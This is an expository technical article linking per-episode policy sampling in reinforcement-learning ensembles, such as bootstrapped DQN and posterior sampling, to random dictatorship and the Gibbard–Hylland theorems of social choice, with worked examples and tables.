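# Letting one randomly drawn policy act for a whole episode: random dictatorship in reinforcement-learning ensembles

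## What are a policy ensemble, an episode and a random dictatorship?

A policy ensemble is a set of decision rules that one reinforcement-learning system holds at the same time. Each rule could run the system alone, so the system needs a way to choose which one acts. One way is to draw a rule at random when a task begins and follow it until the task ends. Bootstrapped DQN, a learning algorithm from 2016, works like this. Social choice theory, the formal study of voting, has a similar procedure called random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one voter and that voter's favourite option wins. The resemblance raises the question of whether a learning system that may follow a different rule from one task to the next still acts as a single coherent agent.

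### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the program, called the agent, is in a state s, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. A Markov policy's probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each situation.

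Many tasks come to an end: somebody wins the game, or the robot falls over. An episode is one run of such a task from its starting state until it ends and resets. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of the field, marks the end of an episode by the agent's entry into a terminal state, after which a new episode can start. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

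G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and about 0.84 if seventeen, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner.

The environment and the policy can both be random, so the same policy may earn different returns in different episodes. An agent therefore compares actions by their average return. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. If the agent knows these values for the best possible policy, it can act well by always taking the action with the highest Q, which is called the greedy choice.

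Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of five positions in a column. The top and bottom positions are terminal, and the three between them are s₁, s₂ and s₃, counting downwards. The agent can move up or down. Reaching the bottom gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving down from s₃ earns the reward immediately, so the move has a value of 1. Moving down from s₂ delays the reward by one step, so its value is 0.9. Moving up from s₂ adds two more steps, because the agent must come back, so its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

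| State | Value of moving up | Value of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 | 0.81 |
| s₂ | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| s₃ | 0.81 | 1.00 |

An agent in s₂ compares 0.73 with 0.90 and goes down. The table therefore determines a policy, so a member of an ensemble can be either a policy or a set of value estimates that determines one. In realistic problems the agent has to estimate these values from experience, usually with a neural network, and the estimates can be wrong.

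### Why a system might hold several policies

Uncertainty is the most common reason for using an ensemble. Two networks that start from different random settings, or train on different samples of experience, can end up with different estimates of Q, and the data may not yet show which is better. The survey *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents ensembles as a response to known weaknesses of single learners, including overfitting and the spread of errors from one estimate to the next. Designers often deliberately keep the members different, and *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) lists several techniques for this, including random initialisation of the members' networks. Some ensembles average their members' Q-values and act on the average instead of choosing one member.

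A second use is exploration. A greedy agent exploits what it has learned and may never try actions that would teach it more. The simplest remedy is to take a random action now and then, but a system with several policies can also try out different policies. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) built an ensemble purely for exploration, in an environment without rewards. Their algorithm tries to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible over the states. In each round it finds the states the current ensemble rarely visits, trains a new policy to reach them, adds that policy with a small weight η, and multiplies the older weights by 1 − η.

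The remaining case is a system with more than one aim, such as a delivery robot that might have one fast policy and one safe policy. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes an example with two objectives, one of which is mission success. A draw at the start of each episode selects one policy with probability 0.65 and another with probability 0.35. Averaged over many episodes, this lottery did better on both objectives than a third, deterministic policy.

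### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about goals

The agent in the corridor example now has two members. At s₂, Member A rates moving up at 0.90 and moving down at 0.73, while Member B rates moving up at 0.73 and moving down at 0.90. This difference could have arisen in two quite different ways.

Members A and B can disagree about facts or about goals. Suppose first that there is a single reward at one end of the corridor and the agent has not yet found it. A's estimates place it at the top and B's at the bottom. This is a disagreement about facts. At least one member is wrong, and a visit to each end would show which. Now suppose the designer has given the members separate rewards, so that A is rewarded for reaching the top and B for reaching the bottom. This is a disagreement about goals. Both members' estimates are correct, and more exploration will not make them agree.

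The tables are identical in the two cases, and so are the choices that follow from them. An observer who sees only what the members would do therefore cannot tell whether they disagree about facts or about goals. Giving both members the same complete evidence would show which it is, because that resolves a disagreement about facts but not one about goals.

Voting theory has the same division. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of an election's purpose. In the first, voters simply have different preferences, and the vote should find a candidate who serves their combined welfare. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, each ballot is a noisy estimate of their quality, and the vote should combine the ballots to infer which candidates are better. The second view goes back to the eighteenth century, when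 Condorcet studied voters who rank any two candidates correctly with some probability above one half.

Real disputes often combine differences in information with differences in preferences. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) gives the example of a community deciding how to respond to a pandemic. People's preferences depend on how virulent they think the disease is, and they have only noisy signals of that. But two people who receive the same signal may want different responses.

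Members of an ensemble can disagree about facts or about goals. The members of bootstrapped DQN all estimate returns for the same reward, so they disagree about facts. The delivery robot's fast and safe policies disagree about goals. The exploration ensemble of Hazan and colleagues is harder to classify. Its policies pursue different rewards, so they disagree about goals, but the algorithm creates those rewards to serve a single overall objective.

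### Voting rules that return a lottery

An ordinary voting rule takes ballots and returns a winner. A rule can instead return a lottery, which assigns each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A random draw then picks the winner. Gibbard (1977) studied such rules in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* and called them decision schemes. His first example is to put everyone's ballot in a hat, draw one, and choose the option ranked first on it.

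That is a random dictatorship in which every voter has the same chance. The general form, as Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, define it, chooses each voter with a fixed probability and implements that voter's favourite alternative. Write wᵢ for the probability of drawing voter i, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The probability that option x wins is then the total weight of the voters who rank x first:

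p(x) = sum of wᵢ over all voters i whose favourite is x.

The weights are part of the rule and don't depend on the ballots. Only the random dictatorship with equal weights treats every voter alike, as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes. The definition also assumes that each voter has exactly one favourite. If a voter's top options can tie, the rule needs an extra step to choose between them.

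Suppose three voters rank the options a, b and c as follows.

| Voter | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | a | b | c |
| 2 | 0.3 | c | b | a |
| 3 | 0.2 | b | a | c |

Random dictatorship selects a with probability 0.5, c with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.2. If voter 3 swapped a and b, the probability of a would rise to 0.7 and that of b would fall to zero. If voter 2 swapped b and a at the lower end of the ballot, the probabilities would not change, because the rule uses only first choices.

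Many lottery rules are not random dictatorships. In another of Gibbard's examples, the organiser draws two options from the hat and the voters choose between them by majority. On the ballots above, b beats a and c, and a beats c, so b wins with probability 2/3, a with probability 1/3, and c never. Random dictatorship gives c a chance because one voter likes it best, although the other two put it last. Gibbard's theorem is, roughly, that with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that never reward a dishonest ballot and never pick an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

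### The two procedures in symbols

Let an ensemble have members with policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ and weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ.

Per-episode sampling draws one member k at the start of the episode, with probability wₖ, and chooses every action of that episode from πₖ(a|s). The drawn member is the dictator. When the episode ends, the system draws again. Hazan and colleagues state the consequence for whole runs. If τ is a trajectory, that is, a complete sequence of states and actions, then

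P(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(τ | πᵢ),

where P(τ | πᵢ) is the probability of that trajectory when member i acts throughout. The agent has to remember one extra thing from step to step, namely which member it drew.

Per-step mixing draws a member afresh before every action, with the same weights. In state s it therefore takes action a with probability

π̄(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a|s).

Suppose two members have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and in some state the first goes left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. Per-step mixing then goes left with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 whenever the agent is in that state. Because each step uses a new draw, π̄ is a Markov policy if the members are.

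Names for these procedures vary across the literature, and "mixture" can mean either one. In *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) call a draw per episode an episodic mixture and a draw per step a step mixture, though their step mixtures also include systems that redraw only after several steps. Their own algorithm redraws at every step. In work on systems with several objectives, "mixture policy" usually means a draw per episode. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines it as selecting the i-th policy from a set with probability pᵢ, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) adds that the mixing happens only between episodes. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) likewise defines a mixture as following each of several deterministic policies with a fixed probability.

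### What it means for an agent to be coherent

An agent is coherent if a single, unchanging set of preferences could explain all its choices, even if those preferences are not sensible or admirable.

At a single time this is a condition on how the agent's choices fit together. Someone who picks a over b, b over c, and c over a has made three choices that no ranking can explain. When the options include lotteries, the usual standard is stricter. Gibbard points out that if preferences among lotteries meet rationality conditions such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, then a single utility scale can represent them. The scale U gives each option x a number, and the worth of a lottery p is the average

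U(p) = Σₓ U(x) p(x).

With U(a) = 1, U(b) = 0.6 and U(c) = 0, an even chance of a or c has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent chooses a guaranteed b instead. An expected-utility agent makes choices that maximise expected utility for one fixed U. Standard reinforcement learning aims to produce such agents. Murphy observes that choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards is a case of maximising expected utility.

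Coherence over time is a stricter condition because the same preferences must explain both the agent's first choice and its later ones, given whatever it has learned in between. An agent that heads for the bottom of the corridor and turns back at s₃ meets this condition if it has just discovered that there is no reward at the bottom. If it has learned nothing new and its reward is still one step away, the preferences that explain why it went down the corridor cannot explain why it turned back.

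## How does bootstrapped DQN decide which member acts?

At the start of each episode, bootstrapped DQN draws one member at random, with equal probability for each. Each member is an estimate of the action values Q(s, a), and the agent acts greedily on the drawn estimate until the episode ends. The idea comes from Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing between options of unknown quality.

### Thompson sampling on a two-armed bandit

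*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to clinical trials, where researchers had to divide their effort between two treatments without knowing which was better. The usual model is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, called arms, that each succeed with a fixed probability the agent does not know.

The agent represents its beliefs about an arm as a probability distribution over the arm's success rate. This distribution is called the prior before the agent sees any evidence and the posterior afterward. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures the posterior is the beta distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1), whose mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Thompson sampling draws one success rate from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the higher draw.

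Suppose arm A has succeeded twice and failed once, and the agent has not yet tried arm B. The posterior for A is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, and the posterior for B is Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. A greedy agent pulls A, but Thompson sampling pulls B with probability 0.4. The result of that pull changes the probabilities for the next one.

| Record of arm B | Posterior for B | Probability of pulling A | Probability of pulling B |
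|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | Beta(1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One failure | Beta(1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One success | Beta(2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Because the draws come from the posteriors, the probability of pulling an arm equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best arm. This makes the exploration selective. In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has pulled arms X and Y 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm Z five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling pulls X, Y and Z with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never pulls Y, which is almost certainly worse than X, but it still tests Z. An agent that explored by taking random actions would test Y as often as Z.

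### From one pull to a whole episode

A pull of an arm gives its result at once, but an agent in the corridor of the previous section that suspects a reward at the top has to make several moves in the same direction to find out. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) adapted the method to tasks of this kind. The agent keeps a posterior over whole environments, including every reward and every probability of moving from one state to another. At the start of an episode, it draws one complete model of the environment from this posterior, computes the best policy for that model, and follows it to the end.

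An earlier method drew new models as often as possible. Strens argued for keeping each model for a while so that the agent explores consistently, much as a person tests one hypothesis before forming another. For tasks with no natural end, Strens proposed drawing a new model after a fixed number of steps, related to how far ahead the agent has to plan.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed the algorithm posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, and proved a limit on how much it loses while it learns. The measure of loss is regret: the expected reward under the best policy minus the expected reward under the policies the agent actually followed, added up over all episodes. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most

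τS√(AT),

where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps.

The bound grows with √T, whereas the regret of an agent that never improved would grow in proportion to T. A hundred times as many steps raise the bound only tenfold, so the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth. The bound can be loose early on. With 100 states, 2 actions and episodes of 20 steps, it stays above T, the largest possible regret, until about eight million steps. It also applies to regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, so it does not guarantee the same performance in the worst one.

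The proof uses the fact that, given what the agent has seen, the drawn model and the real environment have the same probability distribution. The best possible return is therefore the same in both, on average. This means that an episode's regret equals, on average, the gap between the policy's return in the drawn model and its return in the real environment. Such a gap can arise only if the model is wrong about something the policy encounters. Because the agent is following that policy, it collects data where the error matters.

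Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, improved the bound by replacing S with √S. In their simulations, PSRL also did far better than algorithms based on optimism, in which the agent assumes the best that the data still allow. Their bound required a prior under which experience in one state reveals nothing about another. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same rate for every prior, once the number of episodes is large. If the environment's rules can differ from one step of the episode to the next, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. By this measure, drawing one hypothesis and committing to it for an episode is therefore about as good as any way of exploring.

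PSRL samples a model from the posterior instead of from a list of members, so each draw can produce any model the posterior allows. New evidence changes how probable each model is.

### The algorithm line by line

PSRL has to solve the drawn model completely before each episode, which is usually impossible for a task as large as a video game. Osband, Blundell and colleagues avoided this in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) by drawing a value estimate directly. They started from DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), for instance from the pixels on a screen. Bootstrapped DQN gives this network K outputs, called heads, which are the members of the ensemble. Each head makes its own estimate of every action's value. The heads can share the lower layers, which saves computation but makes them less diverse.

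The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set up the heads Q₁, …, Q_K with random initial weights, and an empty replay buffer, which will store experience for training.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a number k from 1 to K, each with probability 1/K.
3. In the current state s, take the action a with the highest Q_k(s, a).
4. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
5. Draw a mask m, a list with one entry for each head, which determines which heads will learn from this step.
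6. Store s, a, r, s′ and m in the buffer.
7. Repeat from line 3 until the episode ends, then return to line 2.

Every few steps the system also trains the heads on a random batch from the buffer. Each head j has a target for each stored step:

y_j = r + γQ_j⁻(s′, a*).

Here a* is the action with the highest current Q_j value in s′. Q_j⁻ is head j's target network, an older copy of the head that stays fixed for thousands of steps to keep training stable. Training moves Q_j(s, a) towards y_j by an amount proportional to m_j(y_j − Q_j(s, a)). If m_j is 0, head j learns nothing from that step.

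Bootstrapped DQN is named after the bootstrap in statistics, which its masks imitate. The bootstrap measures the uncertainty of an estimate by recomputing it on many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the results vary. Masks produce a similar effect without storing a separate dataset for each head. With three heads, the mask (1, 0, 1) means that heads 1 and 3 train on the step and head 2 does not. If each entry is 1 with probability 0.5, each head learns from a different random half of the data.

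Each of the K heads in bootstrapped DQN always has probability 1/K of being drawn. Evidence changes the heads' estimates, whereas in the bandit example it changed the probability of each hypothesis. Suppose four heads out of ten favour going up from the starting state, so the first move is up with probability 0.4. If the agent goes up and finds nothing, training lowers those heads' estimates for that move, and some of them will come to favour going down.

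The share of heads that favour an action is therefore a coarse estimate of the probability that the action is best. With ten heads, the share can only be a multiple of 0.1, so an action with a 3% chance of being best will often have no head that favours it.

After drawing a head, the algorithm keeps it for the whole episode, for the reason Strens gave. Osband and colleagues also tested a version that redraws at every step, and it failed on a task that requires many consistent moves in a row.

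### Results on Atari games

Osband and colleagues established the method in 2016 with experiments on 49 Atari games. They trained bootstrapped DQN with 10 heads for 200 million frames per game. It reached human-level scores on average 30% faster than DQN, which explored by taking occasional random actions, and used less than 20% more computing time. On Breakout, more heads led to faster learning, but a small number gave most of the benefit.

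Bootstrapped DQN improved the speed of learning more than the final result. In the table of each algorithm's best scores, it beats the paper's own DQN in 24 games, loses in 24 and ties in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from the discovery. DQN found no reward there in 200 million frames.

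Those scores came from evaluations in which all the heads voted on every action and the algorithm took the action with the most votes. Osband and colleagues found that this vote often did better than any single head. During training, they instead drew one head by lottery for each episode, to gather varied experience.

### Where the disagreement comes from

If all the heads had the same estimates, it would not matter which one the algorithm drew. The masks were meant to keep the estimates different, but on Atari the algorithm did about equally well however much data the heads shared. Osband and colleagues therefore gave every head all the data, which saved computation. As a result, there was no bootstrap in the strict sense, and each head learned mostly from episodes that other heads had controlled. Later research found that learning this way can weaken the individual heads.

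The main source of disagreement was the random initial weights. Two heads can agree wherever they have data and still make different predictions about situations the agent has never seen. Separate target networks can then widen small differences. Suppose two heads train on the same step, with a reward of 0 and γ = 0.99, and their target networks estimate the next state's value at 0.2 and 1.0. Their targets are then 0.198 and 0.99, so the same experience moves the heads towards different values. Osband and colleagues offered this as a likely explanation, but called the result strange and said it needed more research.

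Such disagreement is useful even if every head starts with a bad policy, as long as one head overrates an action that the agent has not yet tried. Training carries this high value back to earlier states, so when the algorithm draws that head, the agent moves toward the untried action. If the action turns out to be worthless, the new data corrects the estimate.

Random weights are not always enough. Before an agent has found any reward, every target in its data pushes the heads towards 0, and a neural network may extend that prediction to states it has never visited. All the heads then agree that there is nothing to find. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving each member a second, random network that never changes. The member's estimate is the sum

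Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a),

where f_k is the part that learns and p_k is the fixed part, the prior function.

Suppose p_k is 0.3 for an action that the agent has often tried without reward. Training moves f_k to about −0.3, which brings the sum to about 0. For an untried action elsewhere, p_k might be 0.8. Training has had no data there to make f_k cancel that value, so member k may still predict a reward. Another member has a different prior function and may predict rewards somewhere else. Training brings the members' predictions together where there is data, but they can still differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure provably gives exact draws from the posterior. The algorithm still chooses which member acts by drawing one uniformly and following it for the episode.

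### Is the set of possible dictators fixed?

Bootstrapped DQN draws from the same K heads in every episode, although training changes their estimates. Research published in 2026 shows that this is only one way to implement Thompson sampling.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) introduced DP-DQN, which needs only one network. Before each episode, the algorithm generates 50 new artificial transitions, with random states, actions and rewards, and gives them random weights. It then briefly trains the network on a mixture of real and artificial transitions. The trained network is approximately a draw from a posterior over value functions. The algorithm freezes it and follows it greedily for the whole episode. The artificial transitions serve the same purpose as the prior functions, because they lead the network to predict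 rewards in places the agent has not seen. Their weight falls as the agent meets real transitions that its estimates failed to predict.

Vashishtha tested DP-DQN on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must make N correct moves in a row to reach the only reward. Each correct move carries a small penalty, and a single mistake makes the reward unreachable. Random exploration would need about 2^N episodes, or roughly a million for N = 20. DP-DQN settled on the best policy after 602 episodes on average, while bootstrapped DQN with 20 heads and prior functions needed 5,210. At N = 50, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible paths, DP-DQN needed 1,925. Without the invented transitions, it found the reward in none of ten runs at N = 20, which supports the 2018 argument that resampling real data is not enough. The algorithm did have some help, since the invented rewards ranged up to the size of the real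 one.

DP-DQN trains a new dictator for each episode, replacing the previous one, instead of keeping a fixed ensemble. PSRL can also draw a different hypothesis for each episode. However, exact posterior sampling makes a fresh draw each time, whereas DP-DQN starts each round of training from the previous network's weights, so its successive dictators may have more in common than exact draws would.

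*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) studies how large a panel needs to be in linear bandits, where d numbers describe each option and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The agent holds m estimates of the weights and draws one uniformly at random before every choice, so each choice is like a one-step episode. Earlier research had shown that with d/2 members or fewer, regret can grow in proportion to the number of choices, meaning the agent never learns to choose well. In a small panel, there may be no member whose estimate of a good option is high enough for the agent to try it.

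The best earlier guarantee needed a number of members proportional to d log T. Hwang and Oh reduced this to roughly d log d + d log log T. In their experiment, with d = 30 and T = 10,000, the formulas gave 178 members instead of 553, and regret was about the same. Fewer members are enough because the algorithm redraws the random noise that makes them differ whenever the accumulated data has changed substantially. This replaces all the members but keeps their number fixed. The proof does not cover neural networks, so it does not show whether ten heads were enough for Atari.

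Other recent algorithms keep several estimates but do not draw one at random to choose actions. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) object that bootstrapped DQN needs a large ensemble and a decision about how often to switch members. Their algorithm, VBE, has one main value estimate and a separate ensemble that learns to predict random value functions. VBE uses the ensemble's largest error for an action as a bonus, which makes poorly understood actions more attractive. It outperformed bootstrapped DQN on several standard tests of exploration.

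*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) also uses optimism. Its algorithm, DEVOTE, trains a single exploration policy to maximise the estimated value plus a measure of uncertainty, averaged over many plausible value functions. This policy chooses every action during training. The paper compares DEVOTE with an ensemble that had prior functions and drew one member per episode, using three environments without rewards. DEVOTE reached more of the possible states than the ensemble in two environments and matched the best competing method in the third, DeepSea. The ensemble did well in only one environment, a maze.

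DEVOTE also used different prior functions, a different training objective and periodic partial resets of its networks, so the comparison does not show that optimism by itself is better than drawing a member. It does show that a system can use its members' uncertainty without making any of them a dictator for an episode, since all the plausible value functions in DEVOTE affect every action through the average.

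## In what sense is this a random dictatorship?

Per-episode sampling is by definition a random dictatorship if the options are whole policies. In voting theory, Gibbard's theorem shows that random dictatorship is the only rule with two attractive properties. It is less clear whether this result applies to ensembles, because their members only partly satisfy the theorem's assumptions about voters.

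### Members as voters, policies as options

| Voting | Ensemble |
|---|---|
| Voter | Member |
| Option | Whole policy |
| Voter's favourite | The member's greedy policy |
| Voter's weight | Probability of drawing the member |
| Carrying out the winning option | Following the policy for one episode |

The value estimates of a bootstrapped DQN head determine a favourite policy but not a ranking of the others. That is enough for random dictatorship, which uses only each voter's favourite.

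The corridor has three states with two moves in each, so there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. Suppose Member A prefers going up in every state, Member B prefers going down in every state, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Per-episode sampling then follows "always up" with probability 0.6, "always down" with probability 0.4, and each of the other six policies with probability 0. Random dictatorship gives the same probabilities.

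A random dictatorship requires weights that do not depend on the ballots, and the equal weights in bootstrapped DQN meet this requirement. In exact Thompson sampling, the weights change between episodes, but they depend on the evidence for each hypothesis and not on which policy it favours, so each draw is still a random dictatorship.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) also treats whole policies as the options in a vote. It studies people who share an environment but have different reward functions and must settle on one collective policy. It adapts several voting rules to this problem, including the Borda count, which normally gives an option a point for each option ranked below it. There are infinitely many policies if actions can be random, so the paper measures volumes in the space of occupancies instead of counting options. Random dictatorship avoids this difficulty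 because it uses only the top choice on a ballot.

### Per-step mixing is a random dictatorship over actions

Per-step mixing is also a random dictatorship, but it draws a member at each step and takes that member's favourite among the actions available in the current state. In s₂ the options are up and down, and up is chosen with probability 0.6. A member drawn for the whole episode chooses every action in it, whereas a member drawn for one step chooses only that step's action.

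Voting theorists have studied elections in which each option has several components. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Random Social Choice Functions over Product Domains* (Chatterji, Roy and Sen, 2012) analyses generalized random dictatorships, which draw a sequence of voters, one to decide each component. The same voter can appear more than once in the sequence.

If the components are states, the sequence determines which member chooses the action in each state. With two states and Members A and B, there are four sequences: AA, AB, BA and BB. Per-episode sampling draws only AA or BB, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while per-step mixing draws from all four, with probabilities 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. This description of per-step mixing is exact only if the agent never returns to a state, because per-step mixing would draw again on the second visit.

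The two procedures also differ in when they are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever do better by submitting a false ballot. Chatterji and Zeng (2019), in *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains*, note that an ordinary random dictatorship is strategyproof whatever the voters' preferences are. They prove that generalized random dictatorships are all strategyproof only if preferences are top-separable, meaning that changing one component of an option to match the voter's favourite always improves the option for that voter.

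Preferences over policies can easily violate this condition. Suppose a robot can take a bridge or a road, and on the bridge it can walk or run. Member 1 predicts a return of 1 from walking across the bridge and 0.8 from taking the road. It predicts a return of 0 from running across the bridge, because it predicts that the robot would fall. Member 2 ranks running across the bridge first. Member 1 therefore ranks the bridge above the road only if the robot will walk.

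Give the members equal weights, and suppose that they could submit ballots.

| Member 1's ballot | Member 1's expected return, per-episode sampling | Member 1's expected return, per-step mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: take the bridge and walk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False: take the road, but walk if on the bridge | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Under per-step mixing, if Member 1 votes honestly, the robot goes to the bridge, where Member 1 has only an even chance of making it walk because Member 2 may take over and make it run. If Member 1 votes for the road instead, the robot takes the road half the time and otherwise goes to the bridge, where Member 1 still has an even chance of making it walk. The false vote raises Member 1's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Under per-episode sampling, a false vote affects the outcome only when Member 1 is the dictator, and then it gives Member 1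 a worse result than an honest vote would.

### The theorems of Gibbard and Hylland

Gibbard considered rules that turn voters' strict rankings of a finite set of options into a lottery over those options. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utility scale that fits their true ranking. It is ex post efficient if it gives no chance of winning to an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. With at least three options, a rule has both properties exactly when it is a random dictatorship. Gibbard credited this result, a corollary of a more general theorem, to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

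The proof begins with a voter who swaps two neighbouring options, x and y, on the ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can move probability only from the option that falls to the one that rises. Any other effect would let a voter with certain utilities gain by lying. Gibbard then shows that the amount moved is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on that voter's ballot and one that depends only on how the voters rank x against y.

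Every strategyproof rule is therefore a lottery over rules of two types. A unilateral rule ignores every ballot except one, and a duple rule always chooses from the same two options. For example, Gibbard's scheme of drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules.

Ex post efficiency excludes duple rules, which always choose from a fixed pair of options. If every voter prefers some third option to both of these, an ex post efficient rule can't choose either one, but a duple rule must. Because this step requires a third option, the theorem holds only when there are at least three. With two options, majority voting is both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

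Efficiency also makes each unilateral rule a dictatorship. Suppose only voter k's ballot counts, and the rule gives y some chance of winning although k prefers x. If all the other voters also preferred x to y, y would still have that chance because their ballots don't count, and this would violate efficiency. So only k's favourite can win.

Strategyproof rules must stay close to random dictatorship even if efficiency is relaxed slightly. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2023) lets an option win with a small probability even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. With m options, if this probability is never more than (1 − ε)/m, a strategyproof rule must be a mixture that uses a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With ten options and a limit of 1%, that probability is at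 least 90%.

Members of an ensemble usually have numerical estimates, which contain more information than rankings. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Hylland extended the theorem to rules that can use such numbers. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. It scales each voter's utilities from 0 to 1 and assumes at least three options and a single favourite for each voter, but allows ties lower down. Under these assumptions, a rule is strategyproof and unanimous exactly when it is a random dictatorship. Unanimity requires only that an option wins for certain if it is everyone's favourite.

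The start of the proof shows why letting voters report utilities does not help. Suppose the first of two voters likes j best, and the second values k at 1, j at 0.99 and everything else at 0. By naming j as favourite, the second voter would make the vote unanimous and get j for certain, worth 0.99. An honest ballot must be worth at least as much, so j and k together must have a probability of at least 0.99. Dutta and colleagues then show that the division of probability between two voters' favourites cannot depend on the utilities or on which options those favourites are. The theorem fails if unequal utilities must differ by some minimum amount, but as that minimum shrinks to zero, any limit that the rules approach is a random dictatorship.

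### Do members satisfy the assumptions?

Bootstrapped DQN reads each head's highest-valued action directly from its output instead of relying on a report, and training does not reward a head for having its action chosen. Strategyproofness is therefore not directly relevant, and Gibbard's theorem does not explain why the algorithm uses a random dictatorship. Strategyproofness would matter if people with competing interests supplied the ensemble members' rewards, since one of them might gain by misstating what they wanted.

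*Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of voting rules that use lotteries, describes another result that singles out random dictatorship, a theorem by Pattanaik and Peleg. In place of strategyproofness, the theorem requires that removing options never lowers the probability of those that remain. It also requires ex post efficiency and an independence condition. The removal requirement makes sense for an ensemble. If an engineer disables some policies, members whose favourites are still available keep them, and the others switch to their best remaining policy, so none of the remaining policies becomes less likely.

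Gibbard's theorem also assumes strict rankings, but policies often tie. An agent that starts in s₂ and goes down never visits s₁, so Member B expects the same return whatever the policy would do in s₁. B therefore has two favourite policies, which differ only in s₁. This tie is harmless because both policies lead to the same behaviour, so a designer can count them as one option. Combining policies this way is harder if members disagree about where actions lead, as the models in PSRL can, because one member may expect to visit a state that another considers unreachable.

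Other ties do affect behaviour. A member may expect equal returns from two routes when another member strongly prefers one of them. If the dictator breaks the tie at random, the agent may take a route that is worse for the other member and no better for the dictator. The standard remedy is random serial dictatorship, which draws a random order of voters. The first voter narrows the options to their favourites, the second narrows the remaining options in the same way, and so on. This rule is strategyproof and ex post efficient, but it can produce a lottery that is worse for every voter than some other lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong give an example in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*.

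| Voter | First | Next | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tie | b | d | |
| 2 | b and d tie | a | c | |
| 3 | a | d | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a | d |

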